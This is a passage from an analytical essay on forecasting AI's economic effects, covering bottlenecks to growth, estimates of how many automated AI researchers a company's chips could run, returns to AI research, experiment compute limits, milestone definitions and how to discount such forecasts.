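GATE also assumes that software can do physical work without robots, and by default it sets no limit from land or natural resources. These assumptions make its projected growth too fast. Leaving out AI's effect on technology outside computing, such as new medicines or better batteries, has the opposite effect.

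GATE's prediction for AI investment has already failed. The model's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, but actual spending on AI chips and data centres was still approaching $1 trillion a year in late 2026. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that they can't fully explain the gap, and called the model's default prediction of 23 per cent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI presents GATE's results as consequences of the model's assumptions, not as forecasts. The results are good evidence that bottlenecks don't rule out very rapid growth in principle, but they're not a reliable guide to when it would start.

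### Ways around a bottleneck

People may shift their spending to whatever AI makes cheap. A family that can have films made to order for a few pence may eat out less often, so a shortage of cooks would matter less. Computers provide a test of this, and the result supports Jones. According to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of income in American business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent as computing power became far cheaper. People bought vastly more computing, but not enough to make up for the lower price. AI might turn out differently because it can do a wider range of things, but that hasn't been shown yet.

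New goods may also avoid the scarce inputs. An AI tutor needs chips and electricity but no classroom, though a new drug still needs clinical trials. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways to do existing tasks but keep the list of tasks fixed. They also tried adding new goods and report that many of the predictions stayed the same. GDP may also leave out some benefits. Conversable Economist suggests that extra years of healthy life could be worth more to people than AI's effect on growth.

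Robots could take over physical tasks, which would remove weak links instead of avoiding them. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some physical jobs for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. If robots learned these jobs sooner, the share of automated tasks would rise, and each AI worker would become more valuable because fewer tasks would hold back the rest. But robots have to be built, so their number would grow more slowly than that of software agents.

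Substitution also becomes easier with time. A hospital that can't find enough radiographers this year can do little about it, but over ten years it can redesign the department around machines that need fewer of them. A forecaster can allow for this by using a higher elasticity of substitution or by increasing the share of tasks that AI does, but doing both may count the same change twice.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises Jones and Tonetti for treating innovation as if it improved all tasks at once. A bottleneck makes a task expensive, which gives inventors a strong reason to work on that task. Coey adds that AI can help the people who still do it. An electrician with an AI assistant might find a fault in half the time, even if no machine could repair it. This reply is convincing for tasks that technology can speed up, but not for limits such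 as a shortage of land or a law that reserves a decision for a judge.

Recent theoretical work suggests that automation can spread fast enough to overcome bottlenecks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), AI improves as it gathers data from the tasks it performs. Even when tasks are complements, the spread of automation to new tasks outweighs the Baumol effect, and capital's share of income rises. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues likewise find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier than Jones does, and mainly for that reason expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

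These replies keep the formula but change its inputs. Someone who expects AI and robots to do 95 per cent of tasks by 2035 should expect much faster growth than someone who expects 50 per cent, even if they agree about the elasticity and the number of chips.

### What the 2026 data can test

The 2026 survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues gives some support to the cautious side. Most executives had seen no effect of AI on productivity or employment, and the productivity gain they expected works out to a little under 0.5 per cent a year, within the OECD economists' range.

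But the survey is weak evidence of how severe bottlenecks are, because firms were using so little AI. If AI doubled what executives got done in the 1.5 hours a week they used it, and nothing held up the rest of their work, their output would still have risen by less than 4 per cent. Firms' slow adoption of AI could explain the survey results even if tasks were easy to substitute for one another.

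Epoch AI concluded that its 7 million digital workers were also too few to cause explosive growth, even if each could fully replace a person. They equal about 0.2 per cent of the world's 3.6 billion workers. Adding that many people to the workforce would raise world output by roughly 0.1 per cent, which is too little to find in national statistics.

Larger AI workforces should allow a better test for bottlenecks. Li and Bye estimate that frontier agents could work at most as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, or 4 to 19 per cent of the world's workforce. If the agents could do any job as well as a person, GATE's production function implies that they would raise output by 2.5 to 12 per cent, even without more ordinary capital. A much smaller rise would be good evidence of bottlenecks if most of those agents were busy with useful work, but weak evidence if most of the chips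 were training models or standing idle.

Employment figures are hard to interpret. If fewer people work as translators, AI has probably taken over some translation, but the economy's output depends on what the former translators do next. If they become nurses, they relieve a bottleneck, and total employment doesn't change. If they can't find work, employment falls and the bottleneck remains. AI may therefore add more to output when employment holds steady than when it falls.

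Productivity figures have a similar problem because they combine the effect of AI with everything else that changes in a year. Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario begins with income per person growing at 4.2 per cent a year, about twice the usual American rate. Several years of such growth would be evidence against their slower scenario, but one strong quarter would not. The slower scenario puts incomes only 13 per cent above the trend by 2060, so ordinary growth in 2026 can't show whether it is right.

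### What bottlenecks do to a count of AI workers

Bottlenecks reduce the value of an extra AI worker. In the example with half the tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.5, one more worker on any task adds the same amount to output before automation. Once the automated tasks have 100 times as much labour, one more AI worker there adds only about a 2,500th of that amount. This can happen even when the agents all work efficiently and their effective labour has not fallen, because something else has become scarce.

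Bottlenecks don't change the number of agents the hardware can run. They reduce the number actually running only if the lower value of the agents' work reduces demand. Owners will keep agents running on existing chips as long as the work earns more than the running costs, but they may buy fewer new chips. Severe bottlenecks could mean fewer AI workers in later years. Automating a scarce task has the opposite effect, since it raises the value of agents on all the other tasks and gives developers a reason to run more of them.

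## AI research as the test case

A large number of AI workers could matter soonest in AI research. The work is nearly all digital, and AI companies already control the chips to run more AI researchers and don't have to persuade outside customers to use them. The existing workforce is also very small. Epoch AI put the combined staff of the frontier developers at around 10,000 in late 2025, and not all of them were researchers. Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers would add little to the world's workforce, but they would outnumber the frontier developers' staff by 700 to one.

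The agents' ability matters as well as their number. The roughly 30,000 agents that Anthropic was running in August 2026 outnumbered those 10,000 people, but they were not expert-level researchers. Claude led only 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work that month, although Chan and colleagues report that the share had been 1 per cent in March.

### The estimate of 20 million researchers

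Chan and colleagues use the same division as Epoch AI. They take OpenAI's inference chips to be capable of about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day, and a researcher's day of work to need about 5 × 10<sup>5</sup>:

10<sup>13</sup> ÷ (5 × 10<sup>5</sup>) = 2 × 10<sup>7</sup>, or 20 million researchers

They allow for the token figure being ten times too high or too low, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate holds only if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's and OpenAI uses all its inference chips for them, leaving none for customers. If OpenAI gave its automated researchers 6 per cent of its computing power, as the leading company does in AI 2027, the estimate would fall from 20 million to about 3 million.

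The 500,000-token figure is the average an agent wrote in up to eight hours on RE-Bench, and matching eight hours of a person's work could take more or fewer tokens. The benchmark also dates from 2024, and agents now work for much longer on harder problems.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a newer benchmark, allows a better comparison. It gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data and adapting existing models. The model or expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for everybody, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 for 40 hours. The experts worked for a median of 67 hours, a little over eight working days. On average, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got slightly better results than the best expert attempt.

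In one version of the test, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, had to write 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment, unless the experiment finished first. It proposed about 23 experiments per attempt. Writing all 200,000 tokens every time would take 4.6 million tokens per attempt, or 550,000 for each of the expert's working days, which is very close to the figure Chan and colleagues used.

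Costs give a rough upper limit on how many tokens Opus 5.5 wrote. An average attempt cost $282, including about $100 for the H100, which leaves about $182 for the models involved. At the $10 per million tokens that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-5, $182 would buy at most 18 million written tokens, or 2.2 million per working day (fewer if the price were higher). At 550,000 to 2.2 million tokens per researcher-day, 10<sup>13</sup> tokens would support roughly 5 to 18 million researchers. The original estimate of 20 million is therefore only somewhat high for current agents on longer tasks.

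However, two agents that each write half a million tokens a day could need very different amounts of computing power, depending on how much text they reread and how well they cache it. In early trials, Jaffe and Sherburn cut the cost of running the research model about fivefold by making better use of cached text, with no change in its performance. Caching saves money only on reading, so at least four fifths of the earlier bill must have been for text that the model was rereading.

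### What r above 1 means

Chan and colleagues focus mainly on what the first automated workforce would do next. If it finds ways to run models with less compute, the same chips can run more AI researchers, who can then improve the models again. But the easiest improvements are found first, so each one may take more research than the last.

They represent this race with a standard equation from the economics of growth:

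rate of improvement in software = A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

Here A is the quality of the software, E is effective research labour, and λ and β are the exponents for duplicated effort and for ideas becoming harder to find. The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ divided by β. If *r* is 1.4 and research effort grows steadily, software quality doubles 1.4 times for every doubling of effort.

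In this model, after full automation, doubling software quality also doubles the research labour that the same chips provide. If *r* is above 1, the extra labour more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the problems, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if *r* is below 1, it slows.

Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. Better software currently halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability about every 4.5 months, so the next three halvings would take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. After 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast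 as today.

There is too little data to rely on this. Two of the three 90 per cent intervals for *r* include values below 1, and one runs from 0.38 to 2.7. The growth in computing power that may have inflated λ would also make *r* too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which could make *r* too low.

The estimate of *r* can be sound even if λ looks too high, because *r* is a ratio of two exponents and is easier to estimate than either one. The timetable is less certain because it depends on the difference between them. If both exponents were half as large, *r* would still be about 1.4, but a tenfold speed-up would take 32 months instead of 17.

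This timetable depends only on today's pace of progress and how fast the workforce grows from there, so it would be the same with 20,000 researchers as with 20 million. A larger initial workforce could make progress faster from the start, but it doesn't affect whether progress then accelerates or fades.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe diminishing returns differently. They respond to a common view among researchers that agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit, and they compare an agent that helps improve an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If that view is right, adding a thousand identical robots would clear the low branches sooner but would not reach the higher apples. Reaching those would take taller robots, which represent more capable models.

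In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more chips or people. By their estimate, that would require each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to increase research effort by 15 per cent. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive after a 16-point rise on the index, which works out at 9 per cent a point, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the true gain was probably smaller still, but they expect it to grow as models improve.

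### Every chip has two uses

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training and running models, and those experiments need the same chips that run the automated researchers. In TasteVal, 40 H100-hours of experiments accompanied a median of 67 hours of expert work, or about 4.8 H100-hours for an eight-hour day. At that rate, twenty million researchers would need 4 million H100s running around the clock. That is more than twice as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, even though Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems small enough for a single chip.

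In October 2025 OpenAI had about 600,000 H100-equivalents for training and experiments. If 3,000 human researchers shared them equally, each would have 200. If 20 million automated researchers did, each could use one chip for about 43 minutes a day.

How much this slows research depends on how well extra thought can replace experiments. The table uses the previous section's formula for scarce tasks to show the range of speeds at which research would go, compared with today. The calculation assumes that research depends equally on labour and experiments, and that the number of experiment chips stays the same.

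| Size of research workforce | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 0.5, experiments 2.3 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | 3.7 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 1.98 times | 4.5 times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 2 times | 4.6 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 2 times | 4.6 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a workforce a million times as large as today's would get hardly any more done than one 100 times as large. If the company also used half of its experiment chips to run its new researchers, even an unlimited number of them would only bring research back to its original pace.

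The table also weakens one of Chan and colleagues' arguments for a large speed-up. They point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would indeed fall to 18 per cent of its present speed. But ten times as many researchers would raise it to only 1.8 times its present speed, because they would be short of experiments to run.

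### Whether experiments are the limit

Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI research with any confidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and 10 per cent on the final training of its models. The figure shows that experiments use a lot of chips, but not how much progress OpenAI would have lost with fewer chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use changes in the relative prices of labour and experiments to infer how far labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

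Whether software alone could drive an explosion depends heavily on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Suppose a test is informative only if it uses at least 1 per cent as much computation as a full training run. Better algorithms would then reduce the computation needed for both in the same proportion, and a company could run no more tests per model than before. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments have to scale in this way, the limited evidence points against an explosion driven by software alone.

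Cunningham and colleagues cite some evidence that improvements in algorithms have raised efficiency by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. A test on a small model could therefore miss an idea that helps mainly at large scale. But developers already predict some properties of large models from small ones, and automated researchers might find better ways to do so.

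How OpenAI uses its computing power suggests that it had too few agents for its experiments until recently. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the share of its research computing power used to run internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, so it must have started below 1 per cent. OpenAI evidently thought running agents was a better use of those chips than the alternatives. That doesn't mean it would choose another hundredfold increase, which would be impossible if the share is now above 1 per cent.

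TasteVal provides the most direct evidence that automated researchers could get by with fewer experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much H100 time a model needed to match the score of the best expert attempt on each problem. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was only 0.28 times as efficient. Since then the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before.

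The last column of the table applies this factor of 2.3 to the case where experiments limit progress. The maximum speed rises from 2 to 4.6 times today's, whereas increasing the workforce from 100 to a million times today's barely raises it. If experiments are scarce, forecasters should pay more attention to how well AI systems choose them than to how many systems there are.

Extra thought can also replace some experiments. Opus 5.0 was 0.58 times as efficient as the experts when it thought briefly and 1.29 times as efficient with no limit on its thinking. A reliable prediction of an experiment's result saves the chips that the experiment would have used, and models are getting better at making such predictions. On one measure, they have closed half the gap between predicting that the last score will repeat and the best prediction possible.

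These results are hard to apply to a whole AI company. The test used one chip and one experiment at a time, whereas a developer runs many large experiments in parallel. The models could also check their work against a fast and accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that score on four problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', although the drop could be due to chance and the experts had been able to use the score. Opus 5.5 mostly reached the experts' results sooner, and its final results were only about 14 per cent better.

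The models also made some poor scientific judgements. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied from one run to the next, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a good result was due to chance. If a developer had millions of automated researchers with this habit, they could use many chips to follow up improvements that weren't real.

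Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for invention, and found no component that was new to the literature in any of the 540 model submissions they classified or in any of the experts' submissions. Most of the better submissions combined or adapted known methods. The benchmark is therefore good evidence about the ordinary improvement of AI systems, which makes up much of AI research, but it can't show whether models would find a major new idea if given more chips.

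Forecasts can be very sensitive to this evidence. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured rate of improvement into the AI Futures Model, from the group behind AI 2027, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate on their small problems as in frontier research.

### Data, unfinished automation and long training runs

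Even with enough chips, automated researchers could run short of data. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have made models less dependent on internet text by having them attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. This method suits AI research because an agent can change a program, test it and see whether it runs faster. In biology, a similar test may take months in a laboratory.

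Automating AI research could speed up progress unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve AI from the broad ones the wider economy needs. Twenty million automated researchers might make models much better at writing software for AI chips without making them much better at nursing or running a factory. A forecast of progress in AI research therefore shouldn't carry over unchanged to every other field.

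Some research tasks may also resist automation. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. If two processes each accounted for half the cost of training a model, and agents could improve only one of them, they could at most halve the total cost. Progress would then stall until somebody improved the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

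People are one possible bottleneck of this kind. Jaffe and Sherburn added their results to the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues and found that a fully automated laboratory would sustain its own acceleration under most plausible assumptions. If a third of its spending still went to human researchers, the laboratory would sustain its acceleration under only the more favourable half of those assumptions, and under none of them if experiments also took more than about 30 per cent of the budget.

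Long training runs set a different kind of limit, because adding researchers can't make the chips finish sooner. A frontier run can take three months or more. In the calculation above, research eventually produces a year's progress every five weeks, less than half the length of one such run. That pace would require either much shorter training runs or getting most of the progress from improving models that had already been trained. Developers can do both to some extent, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either could go.

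There is no decisive evidence for any of these limits. In a note published by METR (2026), two researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their conclusion justifies including that possibility in a forecast, but not treating it as the expected outcome.

### How far the count can fall

Twenty million automated researchers would be about 6,700 times as many as a human staff of 3,000. If the estimate is 100 times too high, there would be 200,000, still about 67 times the human staff. If it is 1,000 times too high, there would be 20,000, or about seven times the human staff. The two workforces would be the same size only if the estimate were about 6,700 times too high.

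Several moderate corrections can together greatly reduce the estimated number of AI researchers. If each one needs four times as many tokens as Chan and colleagues assumed, and the company uses 6 per cent of its computing power to run them instead of 44 per cent, the number falls to about 700,000. If expert-level systems also cost ten times as much to run as today's, it falls to 70,000, which would still be a very large addition to any AI company. If they cost 100 times as much, it falls to 7,000, little more than twice the human staff.

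The effect on research shrinks much more slowly than the number of AI workers. At an elasticity of 1, cutting the workforce from 6,700 times the human staff to 67 times lowers the speed of research from 82 to 8 times today's. At 0.5, the same cut lowers it only from 2 to 1.97 times. A forecaster who thinks experiments are the main limit can therefore lower the workforce estimate to about ten times the human staff without changing the forecast much. Every tenfold change in the estimate should matter to a forecaster who thinks automated researchers can work around a shortage of experiments.

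The two kinds of limit also last for different lengths of time. If costs kept falling at the recent rate, the decline would make up for a hundredfold shortage of researchers in less than two years. It would ease a shortage of experiments only by freeing some of the chips that the researchers had been using.

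## How to adjust a forecast for limits on deployment

Limits on deployment can reduce what AI workers achieve at different points, so each limit should change only the forecast of the quantity it directly affects. A chip shortage lowers the hardware ceiling, a slow legal department lowers the number of agents running, duplicated work lowers effective labour, and a lack of surveyors lowers the number of claims an insurer settles. A lower hardware ceiling may also reduce the number of agents running, but the calculation already accounts for this, so no second deduction is needed.

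By the same rule, none of these limits should delay the date when AI is first able to do something, unless the forecaster includes the number of copies, or their cost, in the definition of the capability, as some do.

### When one success is enough

If a forecaster predicts that AI will prove a certain theorem by 2028, one proof by then is enough to make the forecast correct. The same is true of a forecast that AI will find a flaw in a widely used program. If AI can find such flaws in 2027 but most security firms take two years to adopt it, the capability date is still 2027. The delay belongs in a forecast of how many flaws those firms will find and repair each year.

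One success can still take a lot of hardware. If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked throughout the 88 hours it took to produce the Navier–Stokes proof, a developer with room for only 100 would have needed about a year to do the same agent-hours of work. A shortage of hardware can therefore delay a capability, but only if the developer has too little for one attempt. In August 2026, Anthropic was already running three times as many agents on its internal platform as OpenAI used for the proof.

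Delays in releasing a model to the public don't change the capability date either. In *Timelines Forecast*, part of the research behind AI 2027, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a certain system internally. They based their forecast on evidence from public models, which they thought would lag behind internal ones by a median of 1.2 months, so they subtracted that lag.

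Limits on AI research, by contrast, can delay later capabilities. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put one milestone about five years later than the group's earlier work had. Roughly one of those years came from accounting for the computing power that experiments need.

### The superhuman coder

That milestone was the superhuman coder, and its forecast date depends partly on how many copies the company can run. Lifland and Jurkovic define it as a system that can do any coding task in AI research, including tasks in any human researcher's area of expertise. The company must be able to use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must, on average, finish these tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

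To meet the definition of a superhuman coder, a company with 1,000 research engineers would need to run 30,000 very fast agents on a twentieth of its chips. If each agent needed ten times more computing power than that allows, only 3,000 would fit. The system might write excellent code, but it would not yet meet the definition, so a forecaster would be right to move the date later.

Lifland and Jurkovic adjusted for cost and speed in two ways. In their simpler method, they extended the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, then added 4 months for cost and speed, with an 80 per cent interval from two weeks to 30 months. In their more detailed method, they started from a system that does as well as the best people on RE-Bench and added the time needed to close seven remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback. For the cost and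 speed gap, the median estimate was 6.9 months for Lifland, 6 for Jurkovic and 13.5 for professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. Each estimate was 16 to 18 per cent of the sum of the same forecaster's medians for all seven gaps.

These estimates are based mainly on falling prices. If the cost of a given level of performance falls tenfold a year, it takes about 18 months to fall 30-fold. If it falls 10,000-fold a year, that takes about four months.

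Lifland's reasoning combined speed with cost when it should have combined speed with the number of copies, an error corrected in December 2025. Under the correction, one agent working at 30 times the ordinary speed counts as 900 ordinary agents, so 30 such agents for each human engineer amount to a 27,000-fold increase in labour. On that basis, Lifland's estimate would have been about 9 months using the trend on RE-Bench, or 22 months using Epoch AI's data on prices.

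The group's later models mostly use a less demanding milestone, the automated coder. In the AI Futures Project's technical definition, this system can replace all of a company's human coders while using 5 per cent of the company's computing power. It has to match what those coders would produce without AI, but it doesn't have to supply 30 times as many workers or work 30 times as fast. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

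The cost of running copies affects this date less than some other assumptions do. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model's date for the automated coder could move from 2028 to 2049 with a change to one input, which determines whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete is easier than the last.

Other milestones have their own conditions about quantity. The AI Futures Project also forecasts when AI will match or beat the best specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. Such a system must be able to automate 95 per cent of American remote jobs, but it only needs to be able to do any 10 per cent of them at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that Amodei's description of "powerful AI" also includes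 the ability to run many copies. Two forecasters who agree about how quickly models will improve can therefore give different dates if only one of their milestones requires many copies to run at once.

### Keeping adoption out of a capability date

In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project stated that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its members had not settled this before, and some had already been leaving out possible government intervention, although the published notes implied that the dates included it. A reader who added two years for regulation to one of the older dates might have counted the same delay twice.

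The group also began to estimate when the automated coder would arrive in three ways, using the length of tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up engineers, and the leading company's revenue. For the second method, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast and that the gain above their normal speed was doubling every five months. He expected the automated coder to arrive when AI made engineers 20 times as fast. At that rate of doubling, the gain would take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19 times their normal speed.

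Revenue is a less suitable measure because it depends on adoption. If hospitals delay buying AI, revenue grows more slowly and the estimated date becomes later, even though the models' coding ability hasn't changed. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and the share of chips that serve customers, and gives more weight to the engineers' speed-up. All three methods gave similar dates, which is somewhat reassuring, but less so than agreement between three unrelated measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs to all of them.

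### What surveys ask

The two median dates from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers don't measure the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for, because both dates are about what AI can do. The medians were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. According to the AI Futures Project, the second question asked when all occupations would become "fully automatable". An occupation is automatable once machines could do it, even if every employer still hires people.

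Both questions were about feasibility. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. The gap between them comes from the survey's wording.

A newer survey gave much earlier dates for a similar capability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of 421 participants expected machines able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers" by 2030, and 90 per cent expected them by 2040. Most participants came through social media and a newsletter about AI, which probably explains part of the 17-year difference from the 2023 median. The definition also excludes a machine that could do every task but at ten times the cost of a person, so falling costs should affect this date even if one machine would be enough to demonstrate the skill.

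The survey had no matching question about adoption, though participants did predict AI companies' revenue. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about their firms' use of AI and its expected effects, which is closer to a forecast of adoption, but the executives were a different group answering different questions. For a cleaner comparison, researchers could ask the same people when AI will first be able to prepare an ordinary tax return unaided and when it will prepare half of all tax returns.

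### From 20 million workers to 180,000

The deductions matter a great deal when the forecast is about quantity. Suppose a company has OpenAI's chips and wants to estimate how much research labour agents like today's could do. It can start from the 20 million researchers that Chan and colleagues derive from 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day, and keep their tenfold margin in either direction for the tokens each researcher needs. The other ranges below are illustrative, but each has some evidence behind it.

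- **Share of chips.** Research agents get 5 to 45 per cent of the inference computing power. In the AI 2027 scenario they use 6 per cent of the leading company's total, or about 14 per cent of its inference computing power if it divides its chips as OpenAI did in 2025.
- **Share in use.** Agents are busy for 25 to 100 per cent of the time. A 40-hour week is 24 per cent of all hours.
- **Quality.** The company can use 20 to 80 per cent of the work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 25 per cent of the work on software that serves models and 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs.
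- **Coordination.** Between 10 and 90 per cent of the labour remains after duplication and waiting. If λ is 0.5, a hundred agents on one project do the work of ten, whereas agents with separate jobs lose very little.

Each of these estimates could be wrong by some factor, so the natural midpoint is the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the low and high values. For the share of chips, the geometric mean is 15 per cent, while the ordinary average is 25 per cent.

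| Quantity | Range | Midpoint | Workers remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens for a researcher's day | 50,000 to 5 million | 500,000 | 20 million |
| Share of inference computing power | 5 to 45% | 15% | 3 million |
| Share of time in use | 25 to 100% | 50% | 1.5 million |
| Share of work that is good enough | 20 to 80% | 40% | 600,000 |
| Share left after coordination losses | 10 to 90% | 30% | 180,000 |

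The chips could support the equivalent of 20 million researchers. About 1.5 million would be running on average, and they would do as much useful work as 180,000 researchers who never got in one another's way. Together, the deductions reduce the count by a factor of about 110.

Even so, 180,000 is 60 times a human staff of 3,000. The advantage might be larger, because human researchers duplicate work too. If agents and people lost the same share of their work to coordination, the ratio would be 600,000 agents to 3,000 people, or 200 to 1.

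### How the uncertainties combine

Multiplying all the least favourable values gives about 500 workers, and multiplying all the most favourable values gives 65 million. Neither is a sensible estimate, because every input would have to be near the same end of its range.

If the errors are independent, a better method is to measure how far each range extends from its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, square these distances, add them and take the square root:

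combined distance = √(*w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *w*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + *w*<sub>5</sub><sup>2</sup>)

Each *w* is the base-10 logarithm of the factor between a range's midpoint and either end. The token range extends tenfold each way, so its *w* is 1. The ranges that extend threefold have a *w* of 0.48, and those that extend twofold have a *w* of 0.30. The combined distance is 1.28, which is a factor of 19. If each range is a 90 per cent interval of a distribution that is normal on a logarithmic scale, the combined 90 per cent interval runs from about 9,500 to 3.4 million.

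The token requirement accounts for about 60 per cent of the variance, so measuring it better would help more than improving any other estimate. A forecaster should use 180,000 as the median of this distribution and about 900,000 as the mean, which is five times higher because a few very high outcomes raise it.

The errors are often correlated. Agents that misunderstand their instructions may produce poor work, spend more time waiting for help and repeat what others have done. Lifland and Jurkovic used a correlation of 0.7 between their seven gaps, since whatever makes one capability hard to develop may also make the others hard. With the same correlation between every pair of errors here, the interval would widen to between 1,000 and 32 million. But some errors offset each other, which would narrow the interval. For example, an agent that uses more tokens than expected may also do better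 work.

Adjusting for quality twice makes the estimate too low. The TasteVal results suggest that an agent needs 550,000 to 2.2 million tokens to match a day of an expert's work. With that range and a midpoint of 1.1 million, the company would get effective labour equal to about 205,000 researchers, with an interval from 33,000 to 1.3 million. Those token counts are already for work at about the level of the best expert, so applying the 40 per cent adjustment for quality as well would wrongly reduce the estimate to 82,000.

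It is also easy to count something twice when choosing the share of chips. The 10<sup>13</sup> tokens come only from inference chips, so if the company gives its agents 6 per cent of all its computing power, the right share of those tokens is 14 per cent. Using 6 per cent would deduct the chips used for training a second time. Time that agents spend waiting for one another could also be counted twice, in both the share in use and the coordination loss.

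### When a discount is only a delay

A deduction by a factor of 110 sounds decisive, but the number of chips is growing quickly. If a discount stays constant while capacity grows, the discounted forecast reaches every level that the original forecast reached, only later:

delay in years = log(discount) ÷ log(annual growth)

Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to serve a fixed model grows 3.4-fold a year. The table also uses the 2.5-fold growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter and the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity over the most recent year.

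| Discount | Delay at 2.5-fold growth | Delay at 3.4-fold growth | Delay at 4.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |
| 10 | 2.5 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 100 | 5.0 years | 3.8 years | 3.0 years |
| 1,000 | 7.5 years | 5.6 years | 4.5 years |

At 3.4-fold growth a year, a tenfold discount delays the forecast by less than two years. The deduction from 20 million to 180,000 delays it by a little under four. Cheaper models could shorten the delay further, since the cost of a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. A forecaster can't simply multiply the two rates, though, because better hardware accounts for part of the fall in cost.

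Coordination losses are constant only if projects stay the same size. If a company puts every new agent on one project and λ is 0.5, 3.4 times as many agents provide only 1.8 times the effective labour. A tenfold increase in effective labour then takes 3.8 years instead of 1.9, and the gap from a forecast with constant losses widens every year. The company could avoid this by starting more projects of the same size, if it has enough useful ones.

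If a bottleneck caps output, a forecast can't account for it by adding a delay. If AI does half the tasks in an economy and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output can approach twice its old level but never exceed it. Reaching 1.9 times the old level takes 19 times as much labour on the automated tasks. Discounting the number of AI workers tenfold would delay that by 1.9 years if the number grows 3.4-fold a year. But adding AI workers to those tasks would never raise output to 2.1 times its old level. That would require AI to take over more tasks or people to move to the remaining tasks, so the forecast has to estimate when one of those changes will happen.

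The same test applies where human review limits how many AI workers can run at once. The relevant growth rate is then how fast the firm can train reviewers or reduce the share of work they need to check.

### Objections to discounting

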